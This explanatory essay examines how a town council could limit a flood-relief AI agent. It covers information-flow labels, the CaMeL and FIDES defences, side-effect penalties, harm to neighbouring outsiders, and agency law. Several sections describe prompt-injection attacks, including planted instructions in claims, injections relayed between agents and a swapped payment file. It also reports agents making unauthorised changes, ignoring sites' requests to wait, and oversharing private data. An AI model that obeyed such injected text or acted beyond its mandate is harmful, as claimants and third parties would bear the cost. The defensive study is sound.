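Timeouts cause a similar problem. If Hale Drainage's ordering system doesn't reply, the agent may send the order again even though the first one went through. The checker should keep the money reserved until it confirms what happened, and give both attempts the same order number so that the firm can spot the duplicate. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. The problem gets worse when the calls come from agents that answer to different towns.

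### Permitted calls with unwanted effects

A policy can work as written while the agent does something the council never wanted. The oldest example is the confused deputy, named after a case that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the computer's billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Every check passed because the system verified only that the compiler could write to the directory, not on whose behalf it was writing.

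Upford's agent is in the same position whenever it reads a claim. The policy above would still allow an order for 4,900 of repairs to a fraudster's undamaged kitchen if the address were on the relief list. The checker could require an inspector's report for each order, so that the agent's permission would depend on evidence the claimant can't supply alone. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

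The agent can act through other people by sending them messages. The policy allows it to write to the duty engineer, who has the key to the sluice gate. If the agent wrongly reports that Downford has consented, the engineer might open the gate within the hour. The checker can confirm the recipient but not whether the message is true. Removing `send_message` would also stop the agent from asking the questions that seem to be associated with fewer breaches. Instead, the council could tell the engineer to treat the agent's messages as unconfirmed and phone Downford before operating the gate.

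The rule on contractors also has a gap. A work order contains a firm, an address, a price and a description, but the policy checks only the first three. Hale Drainage could receive a valid order for 14 Mill Street, in Upford, and do much of the work outside the town by digging a trench from the back garden to a ditch there. An order to wind the sluice gate open would also pass, because no rule covers the free-text description. The council could replace the description with a fixed menu of jobs, but the firm would still decide where to put the excavated soil. The agent's permissions don't bind the firm, though a contract might.

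Some tools do more than their names suggest. Suppose the pump maker updates its software so that `start_pump` also opens the culvert behind the school whenever the water in the pumping station gets too high. The name and arguments stay the same, so the checker still allows the call. MiniScope's guarantee covers only tools that behave as their specifications describe. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes "effect contracts", which would list everything a tool may read, send or change, for the checker to compare with the policy. Someone would have to update the list whenever the tool changed, and the checker would not detect an effect missing from it.

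Even an accurate effect contract for the pump would cover its effects only as far as the outlet pipe. The flow limit comes closer than any other rule in Upford's policy to protecting Downford, but it limits the pumping rather than its consequences. When the river is low, 150 litres per second may have no noticeable effect, but after three days of rain the same flow could be enough to flood kitchens in Downford. The council could make the permission depend on a gauge in Downford, and probably should, but the gauge would rise only after the water that raised it had left Upford.

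## Limiting what the agent can learn and disclose

Upford's policy checks who receives the agent's messages but not what the messages contain, so the agent could send Hale Drainage a claimant's medical history along with her address. The agent needs the medical history to judge whose need is greatest and the address to order repairs. If the council hid the medical history, the agent couldn't leak it but would rank the claims badly. The council therefore has to control where information goes after the agent has read it.

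### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and makes the label follow the data through every later step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels that list the people who may read the data. Suppose a woman at 14 Mill Street, who has dialysis at home, files a claim, and the council labels it like this:

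| Part of the claim | Who may read it |
| --- | --- |
| Address and phone number | Claims officer, duty engineer, Hale Drainage |
| Damage to the cellar | Claims officer, duty engineer, Hale Drainage |
| Home dialysis | Claims officer |
| Bank details | Claims officer, finance office |

Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*. Anything the agent makes from *x* and *y* gets the label *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*), so only people who may read both inputs may read the result. The agent may send *z* to a set of recipients *Q* only if *Q* ⊆ *R*(*z*).

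The agent fetches the claim from the database and has a language model summarise all of it. Only the claims officer appears in all four rows, so only the claims officer may read the summary. When the agent tries to send it to Hale Drainage, the software blocks it. The agent then makes a second summary from the first two rows alone, which the software allows. The software would block the first summary even if it left out the dialysis, because nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's output depend on which part of its input.

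This caution may leave the agent unable to write to anyone but the claims officer by mid-morning, because once a model has the whole claim in its context (the text it works from), everything it writes afterwards inherits the strictest label. Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it in groups of agents, without running any language models. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread, but even the best arrangement couldn't prevent it. Upford might use one agent to read medical details and rank the claims, and another to order the work.

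A second kind of label records whether data are trustworthy. Anyone can write anything in a damage claim, so the software labels the claim's text, and anything the agent derives from it, as untrusted. The software can then prevent untrusted text from determining which firm gets paid, so a fraudster's hidden instructions can't redirect the payment, even if the software doesn't recognise them.

### Noninterference

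Even if the agent never sends Hale Drainage the dialysis entry, the firm might work it out from what the agent does. Noninterference is the property that rules this out. It requires that changing the protected inputs must not change anything an unauthorised observer sees. Let *x* be the inputs the observer may know, *s* the protected inputs, and *O*(*x*, *s*) everything the observer sees. Then for every *x* and every pair *s* and *s*′:

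*O*(*x*, *s*) = *O*(*x*, *s*′)

A language model's output varies from run to run, so for an agent the two sides of the comparison are probability distributions. If the council changed "home dialysis" to "none" and left everything else alone, Hale Drainage would have to receive the same orders with the same probabilities. The definition is hard to test because it compares pairs of runs, so nobody can detect a breach from a single log.

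Information can leak even when every message looks innocent. Consider this short program:

```
a = true
b = true
if dialysis: a = false
if a: b = false
if b: message(Hale, "Good morning")
```

If the claimant has dialysis, the third line makes `a` false and marks it as secret. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line, so `b` stays true without picking up the secret label, and the greeting goes out. If she doesn't have dialysis, `b` becomes false and no greeting is sent, so Hale can tell which is the case by whether the greeting arrives. Computer scientists have known about this kind of gap since the 1970s. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found it in CaMeL, one of the best-known systems for controlling what agents do with data. They designed a small programming language for agents that closes the gap, and gave a computer-checked proof of noninterference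 for every program in the language that makes no deliberate exceptions. The theorem allows one leak, in that secrets may still affect whether a program finishes.

Upford couldn't run its relief service under full noninterference. The mandate puts the greatest need first, so 14 Mill Street moves up the queue because of the dialysis, and the neighbours can see Hale's van arrive on Monday instead of Thursday. To satisfy full noninterference, the agent would have to ignore medical need altogether. Costa and colleagues reject full noninterference for a similar reason: it would more or less forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything secret. Their system enforces a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from passing on secret data directly but not from revealing information about it through its choices.

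### Choosing the exceptions

Hale Drainage needs to know one thing from the medical record, because cutting off the electricity at 14 Mill Street could be dangerous. Deliberately releasing protected information is called declassification. The equivalent for trust is endorsement, which means deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted.

The council could let the agent add one note from a fixed menu, such as "no restriction", "keep the power on" or "ring before entering". A choice among *n* options reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits here, which is too little to convey a bank account number. Costa and colleagues allow for such rules by recording in a value's label how much information the value can carry. But a small release can still matter a great deal. A builder might guess from "keep the power on" alone that somebody in the house is ill. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*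 gives the example of a yes-or-no answer that contains very little information but determines whether a draft may leave the organisation. Somebody with the right to decide therefore has to approve the menu.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of exception differently. If an email lists ten jobs, their agent can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. They chose not to offer declassification in the same way, because whether a private fact should be disclosed depends so much on the situation. By that reasoning, Upford's claims officer should approve each unusual disclosure separately and never mark a whole column of medical details as public.

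### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, apply these ideas to language-model agents. In both, one model chooses the actions and another, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a program before the other model reads any data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software that runs the program records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks them at every tool call. A fraudster could corrupt the address that Upford's agent extracts from a claim, but couldn't add a new kitchen to the agent's plan.

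FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a result has a stricter label than the planning model's context, FIDES can store it in a variable. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents. The model can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the same benchmark and model used to test Progent. Of the planted instructions, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

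| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 percent. The perfect security score is partly due to the labels, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. Upford would have to guess which fields an attacker might choose.

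Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely between studies. In the original results, which *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces, CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5 and 81.4 percent of tasks, depending on the part of AgentDojo, and one attack in 963 succeeded. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two models, and CaMeL completed 37.5 percent with its policies on and 67 to 71 percent with them off. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL often blocked an attack only because the agent stopped after a step or two, which also left the user's task undone. The studies agree much more on security than on task completion, where the results reflect the choice of model and the quality of the adaptation as well as the method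 itself.

The two designs also require different amounts of computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times more because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

Several successors have reduced the loss of useful work. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES and told the planning model about the labels and policies so it could plan around them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted route when a rule blocks its first one. It completed 64.2 to 91 percent of tasks on two other benchmarks, with no successful attacks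 in 1,320 runs.

Garby and colleagues' agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels do little to prevent such attacks, because the user has told the agent to obey the file. An Upford clerk who told the agent to "do whatever the claim asks" would create the same problem.

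Splitting the work between two agents, as Upford might to reduce label creep, creates a new weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a planted instruction can pass through one protected agent as untrusted data and reach the next as part of a trusted request. In the paper's benchmark, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent succeeded when each agent used it separately, and none succeeded when the agents also passed on where their data came from. This last arrangement completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

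### When the agent means well

All these tests involve an attacker, but an agent can tell the wrong person too much without one. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studies agents that include more information than the task calls for while trying to help. It judges such cases using contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this view, sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people first shared it, so no information is private or public in itself.

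*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of an information flow, all of which have to fit: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. The woman at 14 Mill Street told the council about her dialysis in confidence, to get help quickly. If the agent tells the district nurse so that she can bring a generator, few people would object. If it tells the woman's life insurer, most people would be appalled, though only the recipient and the terms have changed.

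A list of permitted readers limits who may receive information but not how they may use it. Hale Drainage may read the address to dry the cellar, but the label doesn't stop it from using the address again next spring to sell damp-proofing. The council could add purposes to its labels, but it would need to find out what uses residents consider proper, perhaps by survey, and they may not agree. For example, some would be glad for the neighbours to know that an ill person lives next door, while others might object.

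CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, tests language models against this standard. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes the benchmark, the model receives an invented person's stored details and a series of tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. Each task specifies which details would be inappropriate to share. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had improperly disclosed about 26 percent of the details at least once after 48 tasks. Special training kept the figure below 5 percent. *Privacy Collapse* found that training a model to be more helpful could make it worse at withholding inappropriate details.

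Larger models may do better, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the released dataset lacks its labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. The growth over time should still concern Upford. An agent that handles hundreds of claims has hundreds of chances to mention the wrong thing, and a single mention can harm the person concerned.

### What members' records reveal about others

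Suppose Upford's claims show that 40 of the 50 houses on low ground by the river had flooded cellars. An insurer who sees those figures could guess that a similar house in Downford has an 80 percent chance of having flooded too, and raise its premium. The owner in Downford never filed a claim, appears in no file and had no chance to refuse. Noninterference doesn't protect the owner, because the agent passes that test as long as changing the damage to the Downford house wouldn't change what the agent does, and that damage was never an input.

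*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this "the externality of inference", after the economists' term for a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. It treats inferred information as something to govern separately from collected information, because inferences raise their own questions about accuracy and legal basis.

Claims also mention outsiders directly, such as a lodger who has moved to Downford or a former husband who still owns half the house. The council can label those details as strictly as a resident's, but it can't label an inference that somebody else will make. A ban on releasing the flood figures would also keep them from Downford's engineers, who could use the same 80 percent to decide which cellars to check first. Under contextual integrity, a workable compromise is for the engineers to receive the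 figures for flood relief and agree not to pass them on to insurers.

### A model trained on everybody

The council can decide which files the agent opens, but the agent's language model already contains information about other people. Its developers trained it on a vast collection of text, which may include an old newspaper story about a Downford shopkeeper's bankruptcy. Costa and colleagues assume that the model itself is trusted and public, so a fact it reproduces from training has no restrictive label. The council could instruct the agent to use only the claims file, but as with any instruction, the agent might not follow it.

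Information the model retains from training can also undo the council's precautions. If a claim omits the person's name but includes their street and a rare illness, the model may identify them from text in its training data. Running the model on a computer in the town hall keeps new data from leaving, but doesn't remove what the model retains from training.

Training the model further on Upford's own claims would make the problem worse. Under the rule for combining labels, only people allowed to read every claim could use the resulting model, and that is probably just the claims officer. The council would do better to keep the claims in a database, where it can label, correct and delete them one at a time.

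### Memory after week six

By the time its accounts close at the end of the mandate, the agent has produced summaries, search indexes and logs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that withdrawing access blocks future reads but leaves stored copies in place, and that nobody can take back information a recipient already has. Hale Drainage, for example, will still have the address on its phones.

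Labels need to outlast the agent for the same reason. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) stores them with the files, so an agent that opens an old summary in a new session inherits the summary's restrictions. *Flowsh* controls agents that work by typing commands into a computer. On office tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer human approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

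Labels could also carry an expiry date. If *T*(*x*) is the date by which the council must delete *x*, then anything the agent makes from *x* and *y* should expire at the earlier of *T*(*x*) and *T*(*y*). Under a 90-day limit like that of Civic AI's River-Steward, a summary that combined a claim with a permanent flood map would expire with the claim. The auditors will want payment records for longer, so the council can keep the claim number, amount and date for them and delete the mention of dialysis. Its contract with Hale Drainage should require the firm to delete the address too, although the council would have to trust the firm to do so.

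### A local server is not local control

A council worried about its data may start by requiring that they stay in the country, or even in the town. This requirement, called data residency, determines where the data are stored but not who controls them. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them. A foreign firm could run a server in Upford's library and still hold all the passwords. The council could also store encrypted claims abroad and still control who can read them by keeping the only key at home.

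Indigenous peoples have thought about this longer than most, having often been the subjects of research they didn't control. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles, which stand for ownership, control, access and possession. Compare them with what Upford would get from a rented server in the library:

| Principle | What it requires | What the rented server provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
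| Ownership | The community collectively owns information about itself | Nothing |
| Control | The community decides how others collect, use and share it | Only what the contract says |
| Access | The community can get its information wherever it is, and decides who else can | Access for as long as the firm cooperates |
| Possession | The community physically holds the data | A building with the data in it |

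The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They also address the purpose of using data, which should be to benefit the people the data describe. The Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona, had given blood to university researchers for diabetes research, and later learned that others had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Keeping the blood in Arizona had not protected them. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples. The findings also concerned every Havasupai, including those who had never given a sample, so consent from individual donors would not have been enough.

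Upford can borrow the practices but not the whole justification, because Indigenous claims rest on a people's right to govern itself and a town council has no comparable standing. The council might also use "community control" to justify controlling its own residents. If it voted to publish every claim for the sake of openness, the woman at 14 Mill Street should still be able to keep her dialysis out of the published version. A fairer arrangement would let the council hold the encryption key, a panel of residents approve new uses, and each claimant veto the disclosure of their personal details. The panel would need someone from the caravan park, whether or not that person is on the electoral roll.

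## Harm to outsiders from permitted actions

After three days of rain, Upford's agent runs the Mill Street pumps at the fast speed. Every pump is on the policy's list and every flow is under its limit, so the agent is breaking no rules and the checker approves each call. By midnight, water is coming up through kitchen floors in Downford. Fast pumping saves Upford 1.0 million and costs Downford 1.6 million.

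A spillover is an effect on outsiders of an action that the mandate allows. Darapaneni and colleagues call this kind of cost an "externality of action". Most tests of agents miss spillovers because they check for unauthorised actions. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, 11 language models carried out 201 office tasks, and software compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of runs. In about half of those runs, the change was visible outside the workplace, often because the agent had emailed someone. But the benchmark counts any authorised change as clean, whatever its effect on other people, so it would not penalise fast pumping that the mandate allows.

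### Four routes out of town

Some spillovers are physical, like the water. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander, and an assistant that learned to help the user. In one version, the assistant could move boxes and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that worked out the user's goal and pursued it reduced the bystander's control over its surroundings in 96 of 100 layouts. In the layout with the strongest effect, it froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. An assistant with the same powers that tried to keep the user's options open reduced the bystander's control in only 27 layouts. The amount of spillover therefore depends on the agent's objective as well as its permissions.

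Agents can also crowd outsiders out of a shared service. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI search agents load web pages. An overloaded website can send visitors a "Retry-After" message, which means they should come back later, but none of the services tested waited as requested. xAI's agent typically sent six requests for each question. When a test page redirected it in a circle, it followed between 57 and 77 redirects, whereas OpenAI's agent followed one. Each user had only asked a question, but the website's owner pays for the traffic. Similarly, if Upford's agent checked the regional flood gauge every second, it could slow access to the gauge for Downford.

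A third way permitted actions can harm outsiders is through prices. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which raises the price for ordinary diners and leaves the restaurant with an empty table if nobody buys. Upford's agent is allowed to pay up to 5,000 for a repair. If it books every crew at Hale Drainage for a fortnight, a Downford pensioner will have to pay more or wait. Price effects need to be counted separately, because the extra money the pensioner pays is income for Hale, whereas nobody gains from the water in the pensioner's kitchen.

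Finally, an agent can solve its community's problem by shifting it to outsiders. When Yang and colleagues' assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it sometimes pushed them towards the square the bystander was trying to reach, then stood on that square for the rest of the run. In Upford, sandbags around the last house inside the boundary might send the water into the first house outside it, and the agent would still record one more dry house.

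### Harm compared with what?

To measure a spillover, someone has to compare what happened to the outsiders with what would otherwise have happened. The second of these is the baseline:

harm = outsiders' loss after the action − outsiders' loss in the baseline

Suppose the natural surge would do 2.0 million of damage in Downford by morning if nobody warned the town. Fast pumping would add 1.6 million, for a total of 3.6 million. A warning would reduce that total by 0.5 million. The harm attributed to fast pumping without a warning depends on the baseline.

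| Baseline | Downford's loss in the baseline | Harm attributed to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state: Downford on the evening before | 0 | 3.6 million |
| Inaction: pumps off and no warning | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Default policy: before the agent, the engineer pumped slowly and phoned Downford | 1.6 million | 2.0 million |
| Default policy: before the agent, the engineer pumped fast and phoned nobody | 3.6 million | 0 |

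The starting state is the easiest baseline to observe, but using it attributes the surge to the agent. It can also create what Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, call an interference incentive. In their example, a person is eating a meal, and an agent rewarded for preserving the starting state has a reason to take the food away. An agent judged by whether Downford stays as it was might likewise try to stop a resident from demolishing a garden shed.

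Measuring the agent's harm against inaction excludes the surge and gives 1.6 million, the figure most people would probably expect. But if the agent leaves the pumps off and tells nobody about the surge, its measured harm is zero, even though a phone call would have saved Downford half a million. "Doing nothing" is also ambiguous once the pumps are running, since it could mean leaving them on or switching the agent off.

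Measuring harm against a default policy can count omissions as harm. If the engineer used to phone Downford, an agent that does nothing at all leaves the town 0.4 million worse off than before. But this baseline includes whatever people were already doing, even if it was harmful. In the last row of the table, reckless pumping had gone on for years, so no harm is attributed to the agent.

The choice of baseline matters in the grid worlds too. Yang and colleagues define the bystander's control as how much information its next three moves carry about where things end up, and they compared each trained assistant with one that moved at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as harm only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. It would not have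 counted as harm against a baseline of inaction, so the rates of 27 and 96 percent apply only to the comparison with a random assistant.

For Upford, leaving the pumps off is a reasonable baseline, provided the mandate also contains a separate duty to warn. The two councils would need to agree on a flood model before the first storm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the pumps had stayed off.

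### Penalties for side effects

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried to build such comparisons into a learning agent's reward. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention a vase in its path, and no designer can list everything the robot should avoid damaging. The early remedy was to reward the agent for keeping the starting state reachable, which discourages irreversible actions. This fails when the task requires an irreversible action. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette has already lost that reward, so setting fire to the kitchen brings no further penalty.

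Relative reachability, which Krakovna and others introduced in 2018, measures the size of the change. For each possible state of the world, let *n* be the number of steps the agent would need to reach it from where things stand now, and *n*′ the number it would need from the baseline. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the penalty for that state is:

max(0, γ^*n*′ − γ^*n*)

The agent's total penalty averages this over all states. Suppose a kitchen in Downford would have stayed dry if the pumps had been off, so *n*′ = 0. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 if the kitchen now needs two steps to dry out, 0.88 if it needs twenty, and 1 if it is beyond repair. The agent therefore still has a reason to limit the damage after the first puddle.

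Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and others, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *a*₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / scale

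Here *R* is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale makes the goals' units comparable. The idea is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably affects something people care about. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalises gains as well as losses. This discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need, but might also make it hesitate to repair Downford's flood wall.

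Krakovna and colleagues proposed the future-task method in 2020, reasoning that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else. The agent earns extra reward for each possible future task it could still complete. To prevent interference, a task earns reward only to the extent that the agent could also have completed it after following the baseline policy. In a deterministic world, the reward for task *i* is proportional to the smaller of γ^*n* and γ^*n*′, where γ is the discount factor and *n* and *n*′ are the numbers of steps the task would take from the current state and from the baseline state. This creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such a world the agent cannot increase its extra reward by departing from the baseline. In their grid worlds, the method avoided both side effects and interference.

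They also found a problem with earlier methods, which usually compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. An Upford agent with this kind of penalty would be penalized for the flood when it started the pumps and would then have no reason to turn them off. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem.

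None of these methods was designed to protect a neighbour. They measure what the agent itself could still reach or achieve, so Downford's kitchens matter only if they appear among the agent's states or goals. Yang and colleagues point out that a bystander can lose control over its surroundings while every state remains reachable, and the penalty then does not capture the harm. Alamdari and colleagues' caring coefficients do include effects on the neighbour directly.

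The formulas are harder to apply to language-model agents, since nobody can list every state of an office or compute how well an agent could pursue every goal in it. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the risks of these agents' actions by testing finished agents. One exception it mentions is POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. This might not protect Downford, because a pump is easy to switch off even though the water it has moved is hard to get back.

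Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of Turner's penalty but replace the *Q* values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action costs more the further its scores are from those of a safe default. After each step, the software adjusts the strength of the penalty:

λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it didn't, η is the step size, and α is the rate of harm the designer will accept. In two quite different tests, the measured rates came close to the chosen targets. But Upford would have to choose α. With α at 0.1 and η at 0.1, one flooded night raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless night lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless nights cancel one flood. Over six weeks that permits about four floods. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes. The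 method also works only if someone tells the software that Downford flooded.

A simpler measure is to make the agent ask for approval before acting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a smaller experiment in which a confirmation policy cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for authorised actions that hurt outsiders. The result would depend on whom the agent asks, since Upford's duty engineer could approve fast pumping without thinking of Downford.

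### The bargain

If Upford owes Downford no duty, Downford could also pay it to pump slowly. Switching from fast to slow pumping would cost Upford 0.2 million and save Downford 1.5 million, so any payment between those figures would leave both towns better off. If Downford instead has a right not to be flooded by Upford's pumps, the pumps stay off unless Upford buys permission. Slow pumping does 0.1 million of damage to Downford and is worth 0.8 million to Upford, so the towns could agree on a payment between those figures. Permission for fast pumping would cost at least 1.6 million, which is more than fast pumping is worth to Upford.

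| Rule | Payment | Upford's final gain | Downford's final gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No duty | Downford pays 0.2 to 1.5 million | 1.0 to 2.3 million | −0.3 to −1.6 million |
| Right not to be flooded | Upford pays 0.1 to 0.8 million | 0.7 million to 0 | 0 to 0.7 million |

Upford pumps slowly under either rule, and the combined gain is 0.7 million. This illustrates the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient outcome whoever starts with the right. The right still determines who pays, which matters a great deal to the people whose kitchens get wet. Without a duty, Upford also has a reason to make threats. Its agent could hire a fifth pump it doesn't need, just to be paid for leaving it off.

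Bargaining breaks down when there are many victims. If Downford has 3,000 households, they can raise 0.2 million by contributing about 67 each, and would avoid an average loss of 500 each. But one household's 67 will hardly ever decide whether the deal goes through, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Giving every household its own right lets the last one to agree demand most of Upford's gain. A council can bargain for everyone, provided it passes the money on to the people who were flooded.

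Hidden effects are another obstacle. A Downford resident who sees water at three in the morning can't tell how much of it is due to Upford and how much to the river. Both towns could gain from a deal over flood warnings, but Downford can't offer to buy a warning about a surge it hasn't heard of, and once Upford explains what it is selling, Downford no longer needs to pay. A duty to warn will therefore work better here than a market.

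The parties also need a way to communicate. Websites can send a Retry-After message, but it is only a request, and the agents ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol through which sites could ask agents for consent and payment. Even then, a site might have little choice. *terms.txt* points out that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI products, so a site can't refuse the AI use without leaving the search engine that supplies roughly 88 percent of referral traffic. Charging per visit can also miss most of the use. Chen and colleagues found that three of the vendors answer different users from one stored copy, so the publisher can't tell how many answers it has sold. Upford and Downford could at least exchange phone numbers for their duty engineers. If Downford had an agent too, the two agents might bargain, though that would bring its own difficulties.

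### Duties to people outside the mandate

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has rules to protect third parties. As *AI Agents and the Law* explains, if an agent discloses that it is acting for someone else, the resulting contract binds that person (the principal) and the third party, but not the agent. If the agent conceals this, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. An agent also implicitly warrants that it has the authority it claims, and a third party who loses money because the agent lacked that authority can sue the agent. Under the rule of apparent authority, a principal must honour an unauthorised deal if the principal's own conduct made the agent look authorised.

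Suppose the council gives its software an official email address and a purchase-order form, and the software orders Hale Drainage to resurface the car park. The council might well have to pay, because Hale could not see the mandate. Suing the software would be pointless, as it has no money and penalties would not deter it. *AI Agents and the Law* suggests that courts may hold developers liable if they conceal an agent's existence or whom it works for. Upford should therefore publish the limits on its agent's authority and have it name the council in every order.

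These rules protect Hale, which dealt with the agent, but not the pensioner in Downford, who had no dealings with it. The pensioner would normally rely on the law of negligence or nuisance. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case on escaping water, a mill owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine although he hadn't been careless himself. Later courts narrowed the rule, and a public body using statutory flood powers may have a defence.

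Liability can produce the same result as a bargain without any negotiation. If Upford must compensate Downford in full, fast pumping is worth 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 million to Upford and slow pumping is worth 0.7 million. But Downford has to prove its case. If Upford cares only about its own welfare, Downford's probability of success affects Upford's choice in the same way as the weight *w* on Downford's welfare, so a 50% chance of having to pay has the same effect as giving Downford half weight. Upford does better by pumping fast whenever the probability is below about 0.13.

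If the boundary between the towns were also a national border, the no-harm rule of international law would also apply. Its classic source is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state's territory, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal let the plant keep operating but ordered controls that tied its emissions to the weather, much as Upford could tie its pumps to a gauge in Downford.

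The rule binds states, so two towns in one country could only use it as a model. It also covers only serious harm, and 0.1 million from slow pumping might not qualify. Failing to consult can be a breach even when no pollution is proven. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult before authorising pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina, but had not broken its duties to protect the river.

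### Notice and a way to object

Downford can't use any of these rights unless it learns that an agent was involved and has somewhere to complain. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for such arrangements in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties. Only two clearly described how to undo or repair an action, and one clearly described a way to challenge it. The document that described a way to challenge an action came from general work on contestable AI and didn't describe a running agent.

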